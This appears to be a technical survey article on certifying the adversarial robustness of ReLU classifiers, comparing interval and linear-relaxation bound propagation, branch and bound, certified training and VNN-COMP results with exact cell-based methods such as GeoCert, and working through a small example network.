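# Topological and combinatorial certification of neural network robustness, compared with interval and linear-relaxation verification

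## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A training procedure fits the classifier's rule to examples. In many trained networks, a change to the input too small to see can flip the label, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a lightly vandalized stop sign that a car can miss. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance of a given input will flip its label.

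Most programs that look for these proofs use bound propagation, which pushes intervals or linear bounds through the network layer by layer to bound the output. A smaller body of work uses topology, the mathematics of shape and connectedness, or the way a network divides its input space into pieces. Some of these methods search the pieces one at a time, and some build the network from a triangulation. Others check only the boundary of the input set, or rely on persistent homology, which records the scales at which the components, loops and voids of a data set appear and disappear. The methods prove different things about different networks, so comparing them requires precisely defined terms.

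### Scores, distances and the robust radius

A classifier computes one score per class, and its label is the class with the largest score. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the input is 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel in a 28-by-28 grid, and the output is ten scores, one for each digit. The inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest score form the decision boundary. In the networks considered here, the scores vary continuously with the input, so any continuous path between two inputs with different labels meets the decision boundary.

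How close two inputs are depends on the distance used. The two common choices are the l∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the l2 distance, which is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ball of radius ε around an input x contains every input within distance ε of x, so a radius means very little unless the distance is stated. In the plane, the l∞ ball is a square and the l2 ball is a disc. The two distances can differ more as the number of coordinates grows. For example, shifting all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1 moves the image by 0.1 in l∞ and by 2.8 in l2.

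The robust radius of x is the distance to the nearest point with a different label:

r(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : label(x′) ≠ label(x) }

The formula uses an infimum (a greatest lower bound) rather than a minimum because the differently labelled points may come arbitrarily close to a tie without including it. Except in the unusual case where a rival class's score ties with the predicted class's score but never exceeds it, r(x) equals the distance from x to the decision boundary.

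A certificate is a proof that the label stays the same for every input in a stated set, usually a ball. A certificate for the ball of radius ε therefore proves that r(x) is at least ε. A counterexample, which is a point at distance d with a different label, proves that r(x) is at most d. Some papers use the word "certificate" differently. Brau and colleagues use it for the guaranteed radius itself. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses it for a list of rational numbers that a second program can check in exact arithmetic, without trusting the solver that produced the list.

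A certificate does not show that the label is correct. If a network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball, as Brau and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore tend to report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both labeled correctly and certified at a chosen ε.

### Failed attacks, soundness and completeness

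An attack is a search for a counterexample. If it finds one, the network is not robust in the ball, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that point. If it fails, the ball may still contain a counterexample, because the attack tries only finitely many of its infinitely many points. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it withstands the known attacks, and then others weaken it with stronger or better-tuned ones. Adversarial training has the same limitation. It fits the network to the worst perturbations an attack can find, which may not be the worst that exist, so the loss it reduces is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

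A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that the label holds throughout the ball. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true claim and refutes every false one. A certificate requires soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

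Albarghouthi ties soundness and completeness to how a verifier models the network. If the model includes everything the network can do, any property proved for the model also holds for the network. If the model also adds no other behaviour, every counterexample in the model is a real counterexample for the network. His example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many networks have used in their units. For inputs between 0 and 1, a verifier can replace the curve with a box that allows any output between 0.5 and about 0.73. The box contains the curve, so a proof that holds for the box also holds for the curve. But a counterexample may lie at a point in the box that is off the curve, where it doesn't disprove the property for the network, so the verifier is sound but incomplete.

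A complete verifier can also find the robust radius to any accuracy by binary search on ε. The obstacle is computation time, since complete verification is NP-complete for the most common kind of network.

### Cells and complexes

In a ReLU network, each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a number z, then outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. When the on/off state of every unit is fixed, each max(0, z) becomes either z or 0, so the scores take the form Ax + c, with a matrix A and a vector c that depend only on the pattern of states. (This literature usually calls such a map linear despite the constant.) The inputs that share a pattern form a cell, also called a linear region. Every unit contributes one linear inequality, so a cell is an intersection of half-spaces. A cell can be unbounded, but the part of it inside an l∞ ball is always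 a polytope, a bounded solid with flat sides.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a network with two inputs, three units in the first layer and one in the second. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line. The three lines divide the input plane into a triangle and six unbounded regions around it, seven cells in all. The second-layer unit receives the outputs of the first three. The formula for those outputs changes at each line, so the second-layer unit's switching line bends wherever it crosses one. In their drawing, this line forms a closed ring of six segments around the triangle. It cuts each of the six outer cells in two and misses the triangle, which makes thirteen cells in total.

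The cells form a polyhedral complex. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, define this as a finite collection of flat-sided sets in which every face of a member also belongs to the collection, and any two members meet in a single common face (which may be empty). Square tiles laid corner to corner satisfy this definition, but bricks in an ordinary wall do not, because a brick shares only half of its long edge with each brick above it. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that a ReLU network with one output is continuous, and linear on each cell of such a complex.

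Within each cell, the difference between two scores is an affine function of the input, so the points where the scores tie normally lie on a flat piece. The decision boundary consists of these pieces, joined at the cell walls. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) treats the boundary as computable from the complex formed by the cells. A verifier can therefore solve many easy linear problems, one per cell, instead of one hard nonlinear problem.

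The number of cells grows exponentially with the input dimension and the size of the network, and Gaines and Bi say that computing the whole complex exactly is intractable for most networks. But they also prove that, for almost every choice of weights, a cell has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. For an MNIST digit, that average is at most 1,568, so stepping from one cell to the next can remain feasible even when listing them all is not.

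A simplicial complex is a stricter arrangement. Its pieces are points, segments, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues, glued along whole faces. For example, a surveyor can model a hillside by measuring the height at scattered points, joining the points into triangles, and laying a flat facet over each triangle. The heights at the corners then determine the whole surface. This can fail with squares, because if three corners have height 0 and the fourth has height 1, no flat facet fits all four. The surveyor then has to cut the square along a diagonal. *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (2022) states the general fact that a map linear on every piece of a simplicial complex is determined by its values at the vertices. The cells of a trained ReLU network are rarely so simple, but a designer can start from a simplicial complex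 and build a network to match.

### The Lipschitz margin certificate

One kind of certificate needs neither cells nor search. Suppose that each score moves by at most K per unit of distance:

|F_j(x′) − F_j(x)| ≤ K ‖x′ − x‖ for every class j

Such a K is a Lipschitz constant for the scores. Let M be the margin at x, meaning the winning score minus the highest rival score. Now move the input by a distance d. The winning score falls by at most Kd and any rival rises by at most Kd, so the winner still leads by at least M − 2Kd. That is positive whenever

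d < M / (2K)

and every such distance is safe. With a margin of 3 and K = 5, the label holds at every distance below 0.3.

The factor of 2 comes from assuming the worst case for both scores at once. If K instead bounds the l2 movement of the whole list of scores, that bound limits the two scores' combined movement, and √2 replaces 2. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove a general version that contains both cases. The idea is older than that paper, and Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, made it efficient enough for large networks and added a training procedure that enlarges the protected areas.

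The certified radius then depends on K as well as the margin. A large margin does not guarantee a large radius, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and K by ten and leaves the decision boundary where it was. Any network built from ordinary linear layers and ReLUs has a finite K, but training does not reveal its value. Each layer's matrix has a largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the product of these factors over all the layers is a valid upper bound on K, though usually far too large. Overestimating K shrinks the certified radius but leaves the proof valid, whereas underestimating K invalidates the proof. CLEVER estimates K from a sample of gradients, so it can underestimate K. Its figures are tighter, but Luo and colleagues note that they do not amount to a formal certificate.

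### Three kinds of promise

Brau and colleagues remark that different communities use "robustness", "verification" and "certification" inconsistently. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish three claims that differ considerably in scope.

The weakest claim covers one trained network at one input. Given the network, an image and a radius, the verifier proves that the label stays the same for every input within that radius. This doesn't change the network, and each new image needs its own proof. A certified accuracy of 90 per cent on a thousand test images therefore means 900 separate proofs. These provide some statistical evidence about images outside the test set, but no guarantee for any of them.

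Designers can also build a network to be robust by restricting it before they train it. If every layer multiplies by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves l2 distances, and then applies ReLU, which never increases them, the whole network has K = 1. The margin then gives a certified radius for any input after a single run of the network. This guarantee doesn't extend to networks trained without the restriction. A small K also doesn't ensure a useful radius. If training ignores margins, the certified radii are correct but close to zero. Randomised smoothing also changes the classifier, which now takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, but its guarantee holds only up to a chosen level of confidence.

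The most ambitious claim is that a classifier is robust within the same radius ε of every input. Taken literally, this is false for any classifier that uses more than one label, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. A true claim must either let the radius vary from input to input, shrinking to zero at the boundary, or restrict the inputs. Brau and colleagues mean the first when they call a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant "globally" certifiable. Albarghouthi does the second for a related property, that two networks always agree on the label. Because most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, he requires agreement only near a finite set of real images.

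### An example network

Two inputs and two hidden units are enough to show how the methods differ. Let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.2)

f = 1 − h1 − h2

and read f as the margin, the score of class A minus the score of class B. The given input is (0, 0). Both units are off there and f = 1, so the label is A. The l∞ ball of radius e around this input is the square with corners (±e, ±e), and the label holds on the square as long as f is positive at every point of it. A verifier receives the three formulas and a value of e. It has to prove that f > 0 on the whole square or produce a point where f is zero or less, and if it is incomplete it may do neither.

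## How do interval and linear-relaxation verifiers work?

A bound-propagation verifier computes a lower bound on the margin f over the ball and certifies the label if that bound is positive. The bound is usually below the true minimum of f, so the method is incomplete on its own. A classifier with ten classes has nine margins, one for each rival of the predicted class, and all nine bounds must be positive (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*).

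The example network has a single margin. At the corner (0.6, 0.6), h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so f = 0. Because of this counterexample, no sound method can certify the square with e = 0.6 or any larger square. Each method below falls short of 0.6 to the extent that it treats h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the least expensive incomplete verifier, according to De Palma. It gives every unit a lower and an upper bound, and computes the bounds of each layer from those of the layer before. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. If the inputs lie in a box with centre c and radius r (a vector with one entry per input), the outputs lie in a box with

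centre = Wc + b

radius = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. A negative weight turns an interval around but doesn't make it any narrower, so only the size of the weight matters for the radius. The rule for ReLU is simpler still. The function never decreases, so an interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (e, e). The first unit has weights (1, 1) and the second has weights (1, −1), so both have the radius e + e = 2e, and both have the centre −0.2. Before the ReLU, each unit therefore lies between −0.2 − 2e and −0.2 + 2e. For any e above 0.1, each output lies between 0 and 2e − 0.2. The last layer subtracts both outputs from 1, which gives

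f ≥ 1 − 2(2e − 0.2) = 1.4 − 4e

and this is positive for e below 0.35.

Both intervals are exact, and the error comes from combining them. h1 reaches its maximum at the corner (e, e), and h2 at (e, −e). IBP subtracts both maxima, as if x2 could equal e and −e at the same time. In a deep network, the same kind of error can occur at every affine layer, and each layer starts from the previous layer's inflated intervals.

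### Lines in place of intervals

A linear relaxation bounds a unit by linear functions of the input instead of by two numbers. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, affine layers then cause no error, because a weighted sum of linear functions is still linear. All the error comes from the ReLUs, but a ReLU adds none if the interval [l, u] of its input z lies entirely above or below zero. If the interval is above zero, the unit is on throughout the ball and h = z. If it is below zero, the unit is off and h = 0.

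The remaining units have l < 0 < u and are called unstable. Between l and u, the graph of the ReLU runs flat to the origin and then climbs at 45 degrees. The smallest convex region that contains this bent line is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The gap between this line and the true output is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l), or 0.5 for the interval [−1, 1]. A wider interval makes a bigger triangle, so loose bounds in the early layers lead to loose lines in the later ones.

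The verifiers CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) keep the upper line but use only one lower line, whichever encloses the smaller area with the upper line. This is h ≥ z when u > −l and h ≥ 0 otherwise.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. It starts with f as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. Where an output has a positive weight, CROWN substitutes its lower line, and where the weight is negative it substitutes the upper line, so the whole expression can only get smaller. Next it writes each z as a weighted sum of the outputs one layer further back, and collects the terms that belong to the same unit. DeepPoly uses the same kind of substitution. The process repeats until only the inputs remain:

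f(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the ball

The right-hand side is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. Over an l∞ ball of radius ε around x0, the minimum is a·x0 + c − ε(|a1| + … + |an|).

Collecting terms preserves the correlations. If two units depend on the same input with opposite signs, their contributions cancel before the verifier takes any worst case. IBP takes a worst case at every layer, so these contributions can't cancel.

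On the square with e = 0.4, each unit of the example has l = −1 and u = 0.6, so the upper line is h ≤ 0.375(z + 1). Substituting the formulas for z gives

h1 ≤ 0.375(x1 + x2 + 0.8)

h2 ≤ 0.375(x1 − x2 + 0.8)

and in the sum x2 disappears. This leaves f ≥ 0.4 − 0.75x1, which is at least 0.1 on the square. IBP gives −0.2 for the same square and so proves nothing there. For a general e above 0.1, the same steps give f ≥ 1.3 − 3e and a certified radius of about 0.433.

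Some error remains at the corner (0.4, 0.4), where the line for h1 is exact but the line for h2 allows values up to 0.3, although the unit's real output is 0. The true margin there is 0.4, and the 0.3 overestimate accounts for the whole difference between that margin and the computed bound. Each unit has its own triangle, and neither triangle rules out a large h1 together with a positive h2 at that corner.

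The lines for a unit require its l and u, so the verifier has to bound every unstable unit in the earlier layers before it can bound the output. It can run a separate backward pass for each one, or use intervals from IBP, which take less computation but give looser lines. Some other tools, including PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List and CORA from the Technical University of Munich, instead carry the correlations forwards using zonotopes, which represent each unit as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables. Because the variables are shared, opposite contributions can cancel there too.

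### What alpha-CROWN optimises

The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. The line αz then never rises above the ReLU, because αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. α-CROWN gives every unstable unit its own α and adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. It also optimises the bounds of the intermediate layers, according to the developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Any slopes in this range give a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time and keep the best bound found so far.

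None of this helps with the margin f of the example. Both outputs enter f with a minus sign, so only the upper lines matter, and those have no free slope. A different output built from the same two units shows the benefit. Take

g = h1 + h2 − x1

on the square with e = 0.5. With both slopes at 0, the lower bound on g is −0.5. With both at 1, it is −0.9. With both at ½, the lower lines add up to x1 − 0.2, the x1 cancels, and the bound is −0.2 everywhere. That is the true minimum, which g attains at (0.2, 0). The area rule of CROWN and DeepPoly picks slope 0 for both units here and gets −0.5, because the rule looks at one unit at a time and the best slope depends on how the later layers combine the units.

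### Branch and bound

When the bound is not positive, a verifier can split the problem into cases. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for ReLU networks. The verifier picks an unstable unit and creates two cases, one where its z is at least 0 and one where z is negative. Within each case the unit is exactly linear, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The two cases cover every input, so proving both proves the original claim. If a case is still undecided, the verifier splits it again on another unit. The cases form a tree, and the proof is complete once every leaf has a positive bound.

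On the square with e = 0.5, the linear relaxation of the example gives −0.2, so it certifies nothing. Suppose the verifier splits on the first unit. If that unit is off, then f = 1 − h2, and h2 is at most 0.8, so f is at least 0.2 and this case is finished. If the unit is on, h1 equals x1 + x2 − 0.2 exactly, but the second unit still has its triangle, and the bound at the corner (0.5, 0.5) is again −0.2. The verifier has to split this case on the second unit:

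- With both units on, f = 1.4 − 2x1, which is at least 0.4.
- With the first on and the second off, f = 1.2 − x1 − x2, which is at least 0.2.

The lower bounds on all three leaves are positive, so the label holds on the square. For a general e, the lowest of the three bounds is 1.2 − 2e. This is positive for every e below 0.6, and (0.6, 0.6) is a counterexample, so the robust radius is exactly 0.6.

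At e = 0.5 the square meets four cells of the network, one for each combination of on and off, but the proof needed only three leaves. The first leaf covers two cells because the bound there was tight enough without fixing the state of the second unit. In larger networks, this reduction is the main reason to combine branching with bounds. A leaf that fixes 20 signs out of several thousand can verify a huge number of cells at once. In the worst case there is no reduction, and the number of leaves grows exponentially with the number of unstable units.

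A split also restricts the inputs. If the first unit is off, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0.2, but the calculation above took the minimum over the whole square. β-CROWN encodes the restriction with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the case where z is negative, adding βz to a lower bound cannot raise it, so the bound stays valid there. In the case where z is at least 0, the verifier subtracts βz instead.

Suppose that a backward pass on the square with e = 0.5 ends in the expression −x1 − x2, in the case where the first unit is off. The minimum over the square is −1, at the corner (0.5, 0.5), but the first unit is on there. With β = 1, the added term is x1 + x2 − 0.2, so the total is −0.2 at every point, which is the exact minimum of the original expression over the inputs that obey the split. The gradient ascent that tunes the slopes α can also tune β. For a split unit deep in the network, β-CROWN adds the term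 when the backward pass reaches that unit's layer, and substitution carries it down to the inputs with the other terms.

Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every unstable unit, no triangle relaxations remain, and the best choice of multipliers gives the exact minimum over the leaf. If no input in the ball produces that combination of signs, the multipliers can raise the bound without limit, and the verifier can discard the leaf. This makes the combined method complete, at least in exact arithmetic. In the running example, the worst corner of each leaf already satisfies the split constraints, so β = 0 is the best choice in every leaf.

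A split can also tighten the intervals of other units. If the first unit is on and e = 0.5, then x1 + x2 is at least 0.2, so the second unit's z is at most 0.6 instead of 0.8. The smaller triangle raises the bound of that case from −0.2 to −0.1, but the second split is still needed. In 2025 the developers of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines all these techniques, added a step of this kind called Clip-and-Verify. They report that it can cut problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying a network used to prove the stability of a control system.

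Verifiers can split the input box instead of splitting cases by the units' signs. Cutting the example's square along x2 = 0 lowers the maximum of one hidden output in each half, which raises the IBP bound from 1.4 − 4e to 1.4 − 3e. With this single cut, plain intervals certify a radius of about 0.467, which is larger than the radius linear relaxation certifies on the uncut square. Splitting the box suits networks with a handful of inputs, but an image with 3,072 inputs has too many directions to cut. Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor (GPU), and much of its speed comes from this parallelism.

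Most of the running time goes into bounding one case after another, so the order of the search matters. Ren and colleagues recorded how α,β-CROWN's bound changes along each path of the tree. In four of their five test networks, more than 97 per cent of the paths showed no fall in the bound at any step. In the fifth, an MNIST network, 72 per cent showed none. The bound can fall because the program optimises the slopes again after each split, and the new relaxation need not lie inside the old one. Since the bound mostly rises, their tool BMiner fixes several signs at once, then searches back for the first case on the path that it can prove. On 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes), this reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

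### Cutting planes and constraints on several units

Another way to describe an unstable unit is to give it a switch variable s, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The ReLU is then equivalent to four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ us, h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

With s = 1 the inequalities force h = z, and with s = 0 they force h = 0. The relaxation is loose because it lets s take any value between 0 and 1, so a unit can be partly on. The last two inequalities then allow the largest h at s = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives the upper side of the triangle.

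A cutting plane is an additional inequality that rules out some of these fractional settings without excluding any real counterexample. α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS infers its cuts from branch and bound. For example, suppose the verifier has already proved the case in which unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off. Any remaining counterexample must satisfy s3 ≤ s7, so the verifier can add that inequality to all the other cases, which strengthens their bounds.

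Multi-neuron constraints link the outputs of several units directly. In the example, the useful one is

h1 + h2 ≤ 2e − 0.2

for e of at least 0.1. If only one unit is on, the sum is that unit's output, which is at most 2e − 0.2. If both are on, the sum is 2x1 − 0.4, which is smaller still. This single inequality gives f ≥ 1.2 − 2e, the exact answer, with no branching. No choice of lines inside the two separate triangles can do better than 1.3 − 3e, and there are theorems on how far such one-unit relaxations can fall short. The constraint is not free, though. To derive it one has to consider the on/off combinations of the units together, and their number doubles with every unit in the group, so a verifier can only afford this for small groups.

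### Certified training and its price

Training decides much of how hard a network is to verify. Adversarially trained networks often withstand attacks, but De Palma reports that verifiers fail to certify them in a reasonable time. Certified training addresses this by including a verifier's bounds in the training loss. The loss that adversarial training minimises is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss in the ball, and IBP supplies an upper bound:

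loss at an attack's best point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from IBP bounds

Earlier certified training minimised the right-hand side, which also pushes the network towards weights that give tight intervals. Surprisingly, the loosest relaxations, such as IBP, gave better results here than tighter ones. De Palma attributes this to the looser relaxations being smoother and more continuous as functions of the weights, which makes them easier to optimise.

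Training with an IBP loss lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and the example network suggests why. Its true margin on the square with e = 0.4 is at least 0.4, so it is robust there, but IBP returns a lower bound of −0.2 because intervals cannot represent a correlation that the function relies on. An IBP loss would therefore push the weights away from a function that needs no correction.

Newer methods combine adversarial training with IBP training. CC-IBP computes the loss from a weighted average of the margins at the best point an attack finds and the IBP lower bounds on those margins. A weight of 0 on the IBP part gives adversarial training and a weight of 1 gives pure IBP training. MTL-IBP averages the two losses instead of the margins. IBP bounds on the resulting networks are too loose to certify them well, so researchers verify them afterwards with branch and bound. De Palma's method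 adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The student trains on the mixed loss plus a term that pulls the activations before its last layer towards the teacher's. He reports significantly better combinations of standard and certified accuracy than the same training methods reach without a teacher.

Recent figures come from a benchmark by Konstantin Kaulen in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). He trained convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. An l∞ radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps.

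| CIFAR-10 radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Kaulen considers the networks state of the art. The standard accuracy of the CNN-7 networks differs by 26 percentage points between the two radii. At 8/255, standard accuracy is down to 57 per cent, yet the verifier certifies only about a third of the test images.

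Certified accuracy counts images left undecided by timeouts as failures. At 2/255, the true robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent for the CNN-7 network and between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent for the wide network. The wide network could be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, since better training is of limited use if verifiers cannot establish the guarantees in a reasonable time.

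### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result incurs a 150-point penalty, and an unsolved problem earns no points. Many of the properties are robustness claims, but others concern, for instance, the stability of a controller or the error of a database index.

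Seven tools competed in 2025 on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The networks Kaulen and colleagues list range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest, VGG-16, classifies full-size photographs.

In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems (93.8 per cent) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. Ladner and colleagues note that, as in the previous year, the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

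The overall percentage flatters the winner somewhat. Nearly a third of the problems come from safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers on which α,β-CROWN solved everything. Without it, the share falls to 90.9 per cent. The results also vary a good deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
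| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (200 image classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 image classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, and a small perturbation leaves most units stable. The vision transformers are much smaller, but their attention layers multiply computed quantities together and apply softmax, so they need relaxations for more than ReLUs. The percentages also depend on how the problems were selected. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer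 benchmarks and removed the images that plain CROWN-style bounds could already certify, so the percentages for those benchmarks describe only the harder images.

ACAS Xu shows progress over time more clearly. Its 45 networks have 300 ReLUs each. When its creators first verified these properties, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Kaulen's certified-training benchmark is harder. He chose its 60 problems to include many that had taken over 100 seconds or timed out, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

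Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a baseline Kaulen also entered, gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branching. It produced 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982, but the totals aren't directly comparable because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and some benchmarks exclude easy images by design. On the malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so branching added almost nothing. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple produced 54 proofs out of 139.

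The competition also tests whether the tools are sound in practice, which their algorithms alone do not ensure. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Rounding errors and programming mistakes can both cause false proofs, which are hard to catch when nobody has a counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. No competitor contradicted it, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which an attack succeeds, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its perfect score on the transformer problems needs an independent check.

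## How do the cells of a ReLU network give exact answers?

Linear relaxation loses accuracy only at unstable units, and no unit is unstable within a single cell. A program can therefore find exactly the nearest point in a cell where two classes tie. By searching outwards from the given input, cell by cell, it can compute the exact robust radius. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) built such a search, GeoCert, in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, and it works because of the way neighbouring cells meet.

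### Why the cells fit together

Cutting a polytope with a hyperplane (a line in the plane, a plane in space) leaves two polytopes that share the cut as a common face. Each unit in the first layer cuts the whole input space this way, along the points where its z is zero. The same hyperplane cuts every piece in its path, so the pieces still meet in whole faces.

The switching surfaces of later units bend at the walls between pieces, because z is a different linear function on each side. Since z is continuous, both functions have the same value at every point of the wall. They are therefore zero at the same points, so the cuts on the two sides line up. Jordan and colleagues prove that when the cuts line up, the new pieces again meet in whole faces, rather than with part of one edge against part of another. They apply this result to one unit after another, layer by layer, and conclude that the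 cells form a polyhedral complex.

The decision region of x is the set of inputs that share its label. The flat pieces of the region's boundary line up at the cell walls for the same reason as the cuts do, so the region is also a polyhedral complex. It consists of the original cells without the parts that the network assigns to another class.

### Listing the boundary of a decision region

A facet is a flat side of a polytope with one dimension fewer than the polytope, such as an edge of a polygon. In a polyhedral complex, a facet belongs to at most two cells. The label is the same on both sides of a facet that two trimmed cells share, and the decision region ends at a facet that only one trimmed cell has. A program can therefore find the whole boundary by listing the facets of each trimmed cell and removing those that occur twice. At most as many facets remain as there are inequalities describing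 the trimmed cells.

This isn't possible when polytopes overlap freely. Jordan and colleagues describe a thick slab crossed by many thin ones. In three dimensions, ten thin slabs can cut each flat side of the thick slab into 56 separate pieces, even though two inequalities describe each slab. In n dimensions, k thin slabs can produce on the order of k^(n−1) boundary pieces, so writing down the boundary can take exponential time.

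The robust radius is the distance from x to the nearest boundary piece. For l∞, finding the distance to one piece is a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. For l2 the function to minimise is quadratic. The distance to an entire hyperplane a·x = b is easier still, because in l∞ a formula gives it:

|b − a·x0| / (|a1| + … + |an|)

where x0 is the given input. This is only a lower bound on the distance to a facet, which covers just part of its hyperplane. In the example network, the second unit switches along the line x1 − x2 = 0.2, which passes within 0.1 of the input (0, 0). The part of that line on which the first unit is on begins at (0.2, 0), at a distance of 0.2.

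### How GeoCert searches

GeoCert explores outwards from the input, since only the cells near it matter. Computing all the cells before measuring any distances would waste most of the work. GeoCert keeps the facets it has found in a priority queue, which always returns the entry with the smallest value. In the simplest version, that value is the facet's distance from the input. The search runs as follows.

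1. Find the cell that contains the input and put its facets in the queue.
2. Remove the facet with the smallest value. If it is a piece of the decision boundary, stop and return its distance as the robust radius.
3. Otherwise, cross the facet. For almost every choice of weights, this flips exactly one unit between on and off, which gives the pattern of the next cell and hence its inequalities.
4. If the search has not opened that cell before, put its facets in the queue. Return to step 2.

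The stopping rule is correct because any straight line from the input to an undiscovered boundary point leaves the explored cells through a facet in the queue, so the point is at least as far from the input as that facet. If the nearest facet in the queue is a boundary piece, no undiscovered boundary point can be nearer.

By the same argument, the smallest distance in the queue is always a lower bound on the robust radius, and GeoCert can report it at any time. The nearest boundary piece found so far gives an upper bound. The two bounds tighten until they meet at the radius.

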